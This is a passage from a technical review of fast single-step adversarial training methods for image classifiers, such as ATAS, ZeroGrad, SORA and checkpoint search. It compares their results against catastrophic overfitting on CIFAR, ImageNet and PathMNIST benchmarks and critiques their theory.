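The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 networks that Huang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with single-step methods. PGD-10 training is the multi-step reference.

| Training method | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 16/255 | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 23.34% | 51.27% | 27.24% |
| ATAS | 45.38% | 21.09% | 48.72% | 22.58% |
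| ATTA | 42.51% | 17.02% | 46.84% | 19.11% |
| FGSM-RS | 42.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On ResNet-18 at 8/255, ATAS comes within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training in about a quarter of the time. It also outperforms ATTA on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, usually by one or two points.

ATTA did not collapse in any of these comparisons, so they don't show whether ATAS prevents collapse. Huang and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of adapting the step because, they argue, the two methods differ only in step size. But ATTA used a fixed step of 4/255, while they report an average of 9.3/255 for ATAS. They also show that a longer fixed step makes ATTA's attack stronger and its networks more robust, up to the point of collapse. The advantage of ATAS may therefore come partly from its longer average step.

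Two other comparisons provide better evidence that adaptivity matters. When Huang and colleagues lengthened ATTA's step to 8/255, the network collapsed, but ATAS did not, even though its average step was longer. They also combined the adaptive step with an ordinary random start on WideResNet-28-10. FGSM-RS with a fixed step of 8/255 collapsed, while the adaptive version remained robust with an average step of 10.8/255.

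The average step size overstates how far the images moved, because clipping shortens the longest steps most. Suppose half the images get steps of 16 levels and half get 5.6, for an average of 10.8. Under the independence assumption used for FGSM-RS, a pixel moves 8 levels along its gradient's sign in the first group and 4.6 in the second, or 6.3 on average. A fixed step of 8 levels moves it 6.0. The adaptive attack was probably about as long as the fixed one, rather than a third longer. If two attacks of equal average length differed in whether training collapsed, that would still be a useful result.

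The exact form of ATAS's step rule seems to matter little. The ratio between two images' steps depends only on the constant c and the images' gradient norms. For norms of 0.01 and 0.03, the larger step is 2.3 times the smaller when c = 0.005, but only 1.4 times when c = 0.04. Over this range of c, AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 stayed between 45.0% and 45.5% at a budget of 8/255, and between 20.4% and 21.1% at 16/255. If ATAS worked by finding each image's best step, we would expect accuracy to vary more when the relative steps change this much.

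### A theorem about a different algorithm

Huang and colleagues also argue that ATAS converges faster than ATTA. They bound the regret, the accumulated gap between the losses during training and the best achievable ones. Over T steps on n images, the bounds for the two methods differ mainly in one term:

$$\text{ATTA: } D\sqrt{dT}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i G_i^2},\qquad \text{ATAS: } \frac{D\sqrt{dT}}{(1-\beta)^{1/4}}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i G_i$$

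G_i is an upper limit on the gradient norm of image i, d is the number of pixel values, and D is the width of the perturbation budget, 2ε. The bound for ATTA contains the root mean square of the G_i values, and the bound for ATAS contains their mean. The root mean square is never smaller than the mean, and it is much larger when a few images have much larger gradients than the rest, so ATAS should have the greatest advantage in that case.

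The comparison contains a mistake, however. Huang and colleagues multiply the ratio of root mean square to mean by 1/(1−β)^(1/4) and conclude that the result always exceeds 1. Dividing their bound for ATTA by their bound for ATAS shows that the factor should be (1−β)^(1/4). For β = 0.5, this is 0.84 rather than 1.19. The ratios they report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Correcting the factor changes these to about 0.99, 1.06 and 1.13, so the theorem gives ATAS no advantage at the usual budget of 8/255. The original conclusion would hold for β = 0, when the rule uses only the current gradient.

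The theorem's assumptions are also far from neural network training. It requires a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the image, meaning that the loss never curves upward as the image changes. But Yao and colleagues proved that, at almost every input, the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network has no downward curvature.

Another mismatch is that the theorem covers steps along the gradient itself, whereas training uses the gradient's sign, which removes the norm. The theorem's adaptive version divides the gradient by a running measure of its norm, so all images move roughly the same distance. Its non-adaptive version moves images with large gradients farther. In training, ATTA moves every image equally far before clipping, and ATAS moves images with large gradients less far. The theorem's adaptive version is therefore closer to ATTA than to ATAS in how far it moves images. Even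 with correct constants, the theorem would not support making the step inversely proportional to the gradient norm.

In the training curves, ATAS's loss under PGD-10 at the last epoch was lower than ATTA's by 0.05 at a budget of 8/255, 0.10 at 12/255 and 0.12 at 16/255. Huang and colleagues link the widening gap to the rising ratios. But ATTA's step apparently stayed at 4/255 as the budget doubled, so its attack covered a shrinking share of the permitted range, which could also have widened the gap.

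### Gradient norm as a proxy for curvature

In the quadratic model, the best step is the slope divided by the downward curvature. If two images have the same curvature, the one with the larger gradient should get the longer step, but ATAS gives it the shorter one. For large gradient norms, the ATAS step is roughly inversely proportional to the norm. The best step would follow this pattern only if downward curvature grew with the square of the norm.

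Cross-entropy loss produces curvature that grows with the gradient, but this curvature is upward, so the loss is still highest at the full step. A peak partway along the path comes from a jump in a ReLU network's gradient, and doubling the logits' rates of change doesn't move that jump closer to the image. So there is no general mathematical reason to expect a nearby peak when the gradient is large.

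Gradient norm may still be connected to curvature in trained networks. When Huang and colleagues provoked a collapse with a long step, the tenth of the images with the largest gradient norms was the first group whose loss peaked inside the budget. The loss surface was less distorted for the tenth with the smallest norms. This is the best evidence that the norm can stand in for curvature, but it comes from averages over groups of images in a network that was already failing. It does not show whether, before a network starts to fail, a large norm identifies the images whose loss peaks inside the budget.

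Changes in an image's gradient norm during training could also be a sign of catastrophic overfitting. In Kim and colleagues' run, gradients became about six times larger as distortion appeared. If an image's norm rose from 0.01 to 0.06, and the running average had time to catch up, ATAS would cut its step from 8 levels to 2.3. But in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, the gradient norm surged only after PGD-10 accuracy had reached zero, so a smaller step would have come too late. Huang and colleagues found that norms and steps stayed fairly stable during ATAS training, so the method seems to adapt mostly to differences between images and much less to changes in the network.

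ATAS might work without tracking curvature. If the loss is linear, an attack raises it in proportion to the step size times the gradient norm. For two images whose gradients have the same shape but norms of 0.03 and 0.01, a fixed step makes the attack three times as strong on the first image, while ATAS makes it 1.5 times as strong. ATAS therefore weakens the attack on hard images, which influence the weights most. It takes its longest steps on images with almost no gradient, where steps should be short under the quadratic model, but a wrong step does little damage because these images hardly affect the weights.

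Shuffling the ATAS steps among the images in each batch could test this. The average and spread of the steps would stay the same, but each image's step would no longer depend on its own gradient. If training still avoided catastrophic overfitting, the method's success would not depend on matching each step to the image's gradient norm.

### DeepFool and the shrinking step

One-step DeepFool, which Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used for training, sets its step more directly, from the estimated distance to the decision boundary. It assumes that the margin, the gap between the logit of the current class and that of a rival class, falls linearly. Moving every pixel by α against the margin's gradient lowers a linear margin m by α‖∇m‖₁, so the boundary should lie at

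$$\alpha_{\mathrm{DF}}=\frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_1}$$

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli divide the margin by the gradient norm and make the step 2% longer than the result. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 64, the step is about 8 gray levels out of 255. Doubling the gradient norm halves the step to about 4 levels.

At a budget of 8/255, robustness still collapsed from about epoch 36, as the perturbations shrank. The gradient norm also rose suddenly, which suggests how the step might become too short. If the loss is steep near the image but less steep farther out, the linear estimate places the decision boundary too close. The attack then stops before the real boundary and the network classifies the attacked image correctly, so training on that image does little to change how the network classifies points farther away.

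Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the shrinking made the collapse slower than in FGSM training. Training did not collapse at a budget of 6/255. Adding a random start prevented collapse at budgets up to 16/255, but the resulting networks were less robust than they could have been.

ATAS also shortens its step when the gradient is steeper, whether or not a shorter step would be better, and this property caused the trouble in DeepFool training. ATAS has some protection because it starts each attack from a saved perturbation, so short steps can add up over several epochs. But its CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 30 epochs, and DeepFool training was still robust at that point. Its ImageNet runs lasted 90 epochs and did not collapse, but they used budgets of only 2/255 and 4/255. It is not known whether ATAS would stay robust on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the length of the DeepFool run.

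### Leaving out the smallest gradient entries

A single step size for each image is not enough when its pixels should move by different amounts. *ZeroGrad*, by Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, addresses the pixels whose gradient is close to zero. A small weight update can reverse the sign of such a gradient, and FGSM then moves the pixel from one limit of the allowed perturbation to the other. These reversals change the perturbation a lot, although the pixels contribute little to the predicted rise in loss.

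The method sorts the gradient entries of each image by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero before taking the sign. On CIFAR-10, it zeroes 35% of the entries. In the three-pixel example, where the gradient was (0.020, −0.005, 0.001), setting the third entry to zero changes the perturbation from (+8, −8, +8) to (+8, −8, 0). The predicted rise in loss drops only from 0.208 to 0.200. In the version where the third pixel's gradient changes sign during the step, the FGSM perturbation raised the loss by 0.176, while the perturbation with the zero raises it by 0.200.

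ZeroGrad starts from random noise and sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, which leaves the noise on those pixels unchanged. The other pixels take the full step of 16/255. Because this is twice the budget, they all end at the edge of the budget after clipping. FGSM-RS with the same step overfits catastrophically, so the comparison isolates the effect of zeroing the small entries.

ZeroGrad does shorten the perturbation as a whole. Golgooni and colleagues measured an average change of about 6.5 levels per pixel for ZeroGrad, compared with 6.0 for FGSM-RS with a step of 8/255 and 6.8 with a step of 10/255. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the FGSM-RS networks reached 45.44% and 45.10% accuracy, while ZeroGrad reached 47.55%. They conclude that their method does more than shorten the perturbation. That is reasonable for robust accuracy, but the shorter length may still help prevent the collapse.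 If we count only movement along the gradient's signs, 65% of the pixels move 8 levels on average and the rest don't move, which gives an overall average of 5.2 levels. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plain FGSM networks collapsed with a step of 6 levels but not with a step of 5.

Small gradient entries are not necessarily unstable, and *ZeroGrad* includes a second method, MultiGrad, that checks for instability directly. MultiGrad computes gradients at three random starting points, then takes a full step of 8/255 from the clean image, changing only the pixels whose gradient has the same sign at all three points. A full step is optimal if no gradient entry changes sign within the budget, and comparing the signs at three points is an approximate test of that condition.

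Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, MultiGrad reached 44.39% and ZeroGrad 43.48%, compared with a published 43.21% for FGSM-RS. ZeroGrad's lead over FGSM-RS was only 0.27 points, down from more than two under PGD. The two new methods differed much more on SVHN, where MultiGrad reached 38.20% and ZeroGrad 30.07%. ZeroGrad had to remove 70% of the gradient entries there to avoid a collapse. Golgooni and colleagues suspect that SVHN needs a higher threshold because so much of each photograph is background. MultiGrad's higher accuracy also suggests that unstable signs are a better criterion for removing entries than small gradients.

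The threshold must suit the dataset and the length of training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 48.00% when 30% of the gradient entries were removed and 45.98% when 50% were removed, so it is best to remove as few as possible. But a run that began by removing 25% eventually collapsed. Golgooni and colleagues returned to an earlier checkpoint, raised the share removed to 45%, and trained for more than 100 epochs without another collapse. ZeroGrad takes almost the same time as FGSM-RS, and MultiGrad takes about twice as long unless several processors compute its gradients in parallel.

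Their explanation of why small entries are harmful is less convincing than their results. They write down the condition for a minimum of the FGSM training loss, including the effect of the weights on the perturbation. The derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, so they infer that the weights may receive a huge update as training approaches a minimum. But ordinary FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed and never computes that infinite term. They did find a large change in the weights and a jump in the perturbations in the epoch of a collapse. But they measured once per epoch, so either change could have resulted from the collapse.

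### Between the sign and the gradient

ZeroGrad either keeps a pixel's full step or removes it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use a gradual version, which changes the shape of the budget. The ℓp norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where p is a number of at least 2, unrelated to the sign vector p. At p = 2 this is ordinary length, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change, the quantity that the usual budget limits. For a linear loss, the strongest perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most ε is

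$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_r}\right)^{r-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1r=1$$

As p goes to infinity, r goes to 1 and the formula becomes FGSM. At p = 2, the perturbation points along the gradient itself. For the three-pixel gradient and ε = 8, the formula gives:

| p | Perturbation in gray levels | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (FGSM) | (+8, −8, +8) | 0.208 |
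| 32 | (+7.9, −7.6, +7.2) | 0.204 |
| 4 | (+7.7, −4.8, +2.8) | 0.181 |
| 2 | (+7.8, −1.9, +0.4) | 0.165 |

Mehouachi and Jabari trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of p. With p = 32 or more, robustness was initially high but later collapsed. Low values such as 2 and 4 prevented the collapse but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD-50. On CIFAR-100, the collapse occurred from a lower threshold, p = 16. They therefore choose p separately for each image, based on how concentrated its gradient is.

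Their measure of concentration adapts the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread out:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

PR₁ equals the number of pixels d if all entries of the gradient have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For the three-pixel gradient it is 1.6, so the gradient is about as concentrated as one spread evenly over 1.6 pixels. PR₁ also determines the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector through cos θ = √(PR₁/d), which gives 43 degrees in the example. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels but the budget makes every pixel move by the full amount.

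The adaptive rule aims to reduce this angle by a small fraction β. An approximation for r close to 1 gives

$$r=1+\frac{\tau\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR}_1}-1}{\Delta H},\qquad \tau=\cos\big((1-\beta)\,\theta\big)$$

The entropy gap ΔH depends on each pixel's share ρᵢ of the gradient's ℓ1 norm. It is the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ minus the average weighted by the shares. In the example, ΔH is about 1.08, so the rule gives p ≈ 77 with β = 0.02, which is close to FGSM, and p ≈ 17 with β = 0.1. The calculation uses only the gradient that FGSM already computes.

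In experiments by Mehouachi and Jabari, adaptive ℓp-FGSM did not collapse during 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, though robust overfitting developed gradually. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, its accuracy under PGD-50 was 19.79%, compared with a published 17.12% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it reached 37.16% under PGD-50, against 25.11% for N-FGSM. Its lead was smaller under AutoAttack, with 25.89% against 22.50% in what appear to be separate runs. They also report 49.62% under AutoAttack in the FastAT Benchmark setting, but that version adds a noisy start and a consistency term, so the result doesn't measure the effect of adapting p alone.

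Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. Within an ℓp budget of ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is at most ε·d^(−1/p). For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8 levels, this limit is 6.2 levels at p = 32, 4.8 at p = 16, and 1.1 at p = 4. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plain FGSM training began to collapse at a step between the first two values, and their step of 1 level, close to the third, also gave low robust accuracy. The networks and schedules differ, but the numbers are close enough that length alone could explain much of the fixed-p results. The adaptive rule shortens the perturbation less when it chooses a high p (the limit is 7.2 levels at p = 77), so length explains less there. Plain FGSM with perturbations of the same ℓ2 length would be a useful control.

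The observation that led to the method has the same weakness, because it compares perturbations of very different sizes. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 collapsed, and training with ℓ2 perturbations of 32/255 did not. An ℓ2 perturbation of 32/255 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each value by only about 0.6/255, roughly a fourteenth of the FGSM step. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore limit the observation to small perturbations in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They also found that PR₁ drops sharply when a collapse begins, but the drop could be either a cause or a consequence of the collapse.

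Their theory assumes that the loss is convex within the budget, so the strongest perturbation always lies at the edge and a step within the budget cannot overshoot it. They support this assumption with plots of the loss around images after ten epochs of ℓp training. Those plots come from a network that had not collapsed, so they don't show what happens to the loss when FGSM training fails. Even if the loss peaked inside the budget, the method could not detect the peak, because, like ATAS and ZeroGrad, it uses only the gradient at the start of the step. That gradient is the same whether the loss keeps rising to the edge or starts falling halfway.

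## Methods that search for or estimate the best step

To find where the loss peaks, a method has to evaluate the network somewhere beyond the start of the step. Kim and colleagues test several points along the FGSM perturbation. SORA compares the gradients at the two ends of the step. A third method, ATSS, also gives each image its own step but sets it from the random noise added beforehand.

### Checking points along the perturbation

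Kim and colleagues call their method stable single-step adversarial training, and later papers call it SSAT or FGSM-CKPT. It computes an FGSM-RS perturbation δ, including the noise, and then classifies c evenly spaced images between the clean image and x + δ. The network trains on the first one that it gets wrong:

$$x'=x+\frac{k}{c}\,\delta,\qquad k=\text{the smallest } j \text{ whose image the network misclassifies}$$

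If the network classifies all c images correctly, k equals c and the network trains on x + δ. The search also includes j = 0, using the prediction on the noisy image x + η, which is already available from the gradient computation. If that prediction is wrong, k is 0 and the network trains on the clean image.

For the three-pixel image (120, 64, 200) used earlier, with four checkpoints and no noise, the search tests (122, 62, 202), (124, 60, 204), (126, 58, 206) and (128, 56, 208). If the network misclassifies only the second of these, it trains on that one. With three checkpoints, the search would test steps of 2.7, 5.3 and 8 levels, and could miss an error that occurs only near 4.

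If a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one unit, FGSM training takes 4 units per batch, PGD-2 takes 6, and the search takes c + 4, where c is the number of checkpoints. The search therefore takes as many units as PGD-2 when it uses two checkpoints, and more when it uses three. In practice it was faster than PGD-2 because the checkpoints need no backward pass. The network does not have to store intermediate results for them, so it can process them in larger batches.

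Kim and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Search, c = 2 | 86.8% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 hours |
| Search, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| Search, c = 4 | 87.8% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 hours |
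| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The search prevented the collapse, and distortion stayed at zero throughout training. It also prevented a collapse on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but accuracy under PGD-50 was 7.8%, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2 training.

Accuracy under PGD-7 reached nearly 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, but accuracy on the test images was only about 34%, which is severe robust overfitting. PGD-2 training showed the same pattern, so the long schedule probably explains part of the low test accuracy. Kim and colleagues present the high training accuracy as a strength, since FGSM-RS never achieved it.

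### A control for average length

The search starts with very short perturbations, because an untrained network misclassifies almost every image before any attack. The average length then grows as the network improves. Kim and colleagues tested whether this gradual increase alone could prevent a collapse. They recorded the average perturbation size of the search in each epoch and used it as the budget for FGSM-RS in the same epoch, but FGSM-RS still collapsed.

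This is better evidence for adapting the step than a comparison with ordinary FGSM-RS, because it rules out the average length as the explanation. But the search also used many lengths within a batch and left the hardest images unperturbed, whereas the control gave every image the same budget, so matching the length to each image may not explain the result. As with ATAS, shuffling the lengths among the images would show whether they must be matched to the images or only need to vary.

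### Why the first error can be a weak example

Kim and colleagues begin with an equation for the point of highest loss along the perturbation, but their algorithm looks for the first point where the network misclassifies the image. These points can be far apart. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 70% on the clean image, 45% halfway along and 20% at the end, and that another class first overtakes it at the halfway point. The loss rises from 0.80 at halfway to 1.61 at the end, so the full step is best, but the algorithm trains on the halfway image.

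This can happen often in a network that has not collapsed. Just before it collapsed at epoch 23, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network misclassified more than half of the test images after a full FGSM step, although its loss was still nearly linear. On many such images, the search would shorten the step even though the full step did not overshoot, and it would not attack images that the network already misclassifies. This should raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, and the table shows both differences relative to PGD-2.

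Training on the checkpoint with the highest loss would avoid this problem without extra passes, because the forward pass that gives the prediction also gives the loss. Teymourian and colleagues describe FGSM-CKPT as if it used one step length for the whole batch, whichever gives the lowest accuracy. That rule would usually choose the full step for a network that hasn't catastrophically overfit, so its attack would be stronger than the published algorithm's.

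### The later failure on CIFAR-100

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, the paper that introduced ATAS, tested the search against other fast methods with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Search, clean accuracy | Search, AutoAttack | FGSM-RS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.83% | 37.06% | 42.95% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.40% | 38.82% | 0.00% |
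| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 71.03% | 1.09% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 75.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The search prevented a collapse in the larger network on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it failed even with ResNet-18, although FGSM-RS succeeded there. It was also slower than in the original experiments. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the search took 0.61 hours, compared with 0.22 for FGSM-RS and 1.23 for PGD-10.

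Huang and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting can occur even when a method checks points inside the budget. The clean accuracies suggest that the training attack was also very weak. Teymourian and colleagues measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 for networks trained without adversarial training, and got 74.08% for ResNet-18 and 76.78% for a WideResNet-28-10, only slightly more than the networks trained with the search. A network often misclassifies images when there are a hundred classes, so the search would leave many images unperturbed and stop early on many others.

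Weak training examples may not be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-100 ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 9.79% under PGD-10 to 4.80% under PGD-50 and 1.09% under AutoAttack. This large gap suggests that the gradients had become misleading, as they do in catastrophic overfitting. Weak training examples and a collapse also occurred together in one-step DeepFool training.

The search also can't correct a wrong direction. That may have been the problem during the stage of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run when FGSM did little harm at any step length they tested. If the network classifies every checkpoint correctly, the search returns the full step, as FGSM-RS would.

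### Using the noise to set the step

In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) aimed to make up for the strength an attack loses when it starts from noise. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, using a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM succeeded 48.48% of the time, while FGSM-RS succeeded 42.36% of the time with a step of 8/255 and 45.10% with 10/255.

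According to Zhao and colleagues, strength is lost because part of the step only cancels noise that opposes the gradient, and clipping prevents the other pixels from compensating. N-FGSM avoids this loss by not clipping to the budget, but its perturbations can reach 24 levels, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its lower clean accuracy to their size.

Their method, adaptive similarity step size (ATSS), draws noise η between −1 and 1 for each pixel and computes the gradient direction v at x + εη. It then measures how similar the noise is to that direction, using both their cosine and the Euclidean distance between them. The step for each image is inversely proportional to the combined similarity:

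$$\alpha\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{similarity}(\eta,\,v)}$$

ATSS takes a short step when the noise points roughly along the gradient, which keeps the total perturbation from becoming too large, and a longer step when the noise points the other way, to compensate. Zhao and colleagues tested ATSS with ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using several attacks including AutoAttack. They report that it prevented catastrophic overfitting and gave higher clean and robust accuracy than other fast methods, with almost no additional training time.

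It is less clear how much the similarity can contribute. If the noise is independent of the gradient direction, about 95% of the cosines should lie between −0.036 and 0.036, and the Euclidean distances should be almost equal. The steps can then differ substantially between images only if the rule magnifies these small differences. A single step size per image also can't correct the cancellation pixel by pixel, because in every image the noise has the same sign as the gradient at about half the pixels and the opposite sign at the rest.

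Like the methods based on gradient size, ATSS sets the step without information about where the loss peaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting largely to perturbations that are too uniform in size, and ATSS fits that explanation better than it fits overshooting. They measured attack strength on a network that was already robust, where longer steps make the attack stronger, so their measurements do not show how long the step should be when catastrophic overfitting begins.

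### How SORA estimates the step

SORA, the second-order adaptive method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the step from the change in slope between the two ends of the attack. For each batch, it adds noise η from within the budget, computes the gradient g at the noisy images, and takes its signs p. It then draws a separate step aᵢ for every pixel value:

$$x'_i=x_i+\eta_i+a_i\,p_i,\qquad a_i\sim\mathcal{U}(0,\alpha^*)$$

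SORA clips x′ only to the valid range of pixel values, so the perturbation may exceed the budget. The backward pass at x′ gives the second gradient, g′. SORA keeps a running average v of the slope ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, called the linearity coefficient, and uses it to set the upper limit α* for later batches:

$$v\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,v+\beta\,\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\!\left(\alpha_{\max},\,\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)\ \text{ if } v<1$$

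If v is 1 or more, α* equals α_max. Teymourian and colleagues use β = 0.05, α₀ = 0.02 and α_max = 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual budget. Because the step sizes are uniformly distributed between 0 and α*, their average is half of α*, or 8/255 when α* equals α_max.

| Linearity coefficient v | Upper limit α* | Average step per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16/255 (cap) | 8/255 |
| 0.68 | about 16/255 | 8/255 |
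| 0.5 | 10.2/255 | 5.1/255 |
| 0 | 5.1/255 | 2.6/255 |
| −1 | 2.6/255 | 1.3/255 |

At v = 0.5, for example, the rule gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, or about 10 gray levels. When v is above about 0.68, the rule gives more than 16 levels, so the cap applies.

SORA saves computation by using the estimate on later batches. Otherwise, it would need a trial step to measure the slope and then another forward and backward pass for training. With the saving, it needs two forward and two backward passes, the same as FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues argue that using an estimate from an earlier batch does little harm, because the weights change only slightly from one batch to the next and all batches come from the same distribution.

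The running average still reacts faster than a collapse develops. If v is 0.9 and the measured ratio suddenly drops to zero, the cap stops binding after about six batches, and α* falls to about 5.5 levels after 50 batches. In the FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues examined closely, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverged, so SORA would have had time to shorten the step.

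A single estimate for the whole network adapts the step more coarsely than the search does. Teymourian and colleagues justify using one estimate by noting that catastrophic overfitting eventually affects all images. But Pan found that a network loses robustness on some images at least 100 batches earlier than on the median image, and an average over many images may hide these early failures.

### What the fixed numerator does

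SORA replaces the length of the trial step in the exact formula with a constant, α₀, to make the estimate more stable. Teymourian and colleagues write that their proof still holds if α₀ is small enough.

The constant still causes an error, which is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. If the loss peaks A gray levels from the noisy image, random steps with an average length of α*/2 give an average ratio of 1 − α*/(2A). Substituting this for v in the rule, with α₀ equal to 5.1 levels, shows where α* settles:

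$$\alpha^*=\sqrt{2\,\alpha_0\,A}$$

When the peak is 16 levels away, α* is about 12.8 and SORA's average step is 6.4. The average step is 3.2 when the peak is 4 levels away and 1.6 when it is 1 level away, so it only halves when the peak is four times closer. On this model, SORA shortens the step as the peak gets closer but does not find the best step. Its average step falls short of peaks more than about 2.6 levels away and overshoots closer ones.

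The ratio can also change for reasons other than overshooting. If the gradient turns until g′ is unrelated to p, pᵀg′ is close to zero even if the loss has no clear peak along the path, and SORA lowers α* to about 5 levels. If SORA prevents a collapse, that does not show that the step was going past a peak, because the method reacts to errors in both length and direction.

### On CIFAR-10 the step hardly adapts

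During training on CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap except in a few early batches. The linearity coefficient must therefore have been above about 0.68 for almost the whole run, so the loss still had at least about two thirds of its initial slope at the end of the step. SORA was in effect a fixed attack, with uniform noise of up to 8 levels and random steps of up to 16. Like N-FGSM, it moved each pixel by 8 levels on average along the sign of its gradient and could change a pixel by up to 24.

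SORA and N-FGSM also gave almost the same results. With PreAct ResNet-18, SORA reached 43.83% under AutoAttack and 79.90% on clean images, compared with 43.95% and 79.05% for N-FGSM. Varying α₀ from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed SORA's accuracy, as we would expect if the formula containing α₀ almost never determined the step. Lowering the cap from 16 to 12 levels had a much larger effect, reducing PGD-10 accuracy by about three points and raising clean accuracy by about four.

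SORA's success on CIFAR-10 therefore supports its use of noisy, random steps but provides little evidence about whether adapting the step helps. The adaptive rule could still act as a safeguard in a run where the loss begins to curve, but this training did not test that.

### PathMNIST

Teymourian and colleagues found that many methods that work on CIFAR-10 collapse on PathMNIST, a dataset of small colorectal tissue images in nine classes. SORA kept readjusting its step throughout training on PathMNIST. The experiments used PreAct ResNet-18 networks, three seeds and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

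| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| ATAS | 62.50% | 0.94% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| MultiGrad | 82.11% | 24.94% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 77.62% | 50.70% |

ELLE, used as a penalty on nonlinearity during training, reached 34.60%, close to SORA's result, but it took about twice as long and used three times as much memory. On SENet-18, ELLE reached 39.88% and SORA 34.76%, though SORA's results varied widely between seeds.

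In an ablation, the researchers removed one component at a time, and the results support adapting the step on this dataset. The complete method reached 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy fell to 17.23% without the estimated step and was 45.35% without random sampling of the steps, the latter a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. Teymourian and colleagues emphasize variability as a remedy for epsilon overfitting, but here the estimated step mattered far more than random steps for each pixel. The noise and changes in α* still provided variation without random sampling, so the result does not rule out a benefit from variety in general.

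The network without the estimated step failed differently from typical catastrophic overfitting, which normally leaves accuracy under plain FGSM high. Its plain FGSM accuracy was only 28.30%, and its clean accuracy was 89.93%, slightly higher than with no adversarial training. It may have learned to resist the noisy, random-step attack used in training without becoming robust to plain FGSM.

The hyperparameter tests give mixed evidence for adaptation. With the usual cap of 16 levels and α₀ = 0.05, SORA shortens the step only when v falls below about 0.2, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped to 19.90%, which agrees with the ablation. But with a cap of 12 levels and the same α₀, accuracy was 46.85%, slightly better than with the default settings, even though SORA then shortens the step only when v falls below about −0.06, meaning that the loss is on average already falling at the end of the step. Across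 all nine settings with the lower cap, accuracy stayed between 40% and 47%. A somewhat shorter step that rarely adapts may therefore work about as well on PathMNIST as one that adapts continually.

Halving N-FGSM's step from ε to 0.5ε also raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Lowering SORA's cap reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 too, but by less. In these experiments, adaptation helps mainly because one set of hyperparameters works on both datasets. This is useful because a fast method loses its advantage if finding a safe step takes many training runs. The results give weaker support to the idea that the step must adapt to the loss surface from batch to batch.

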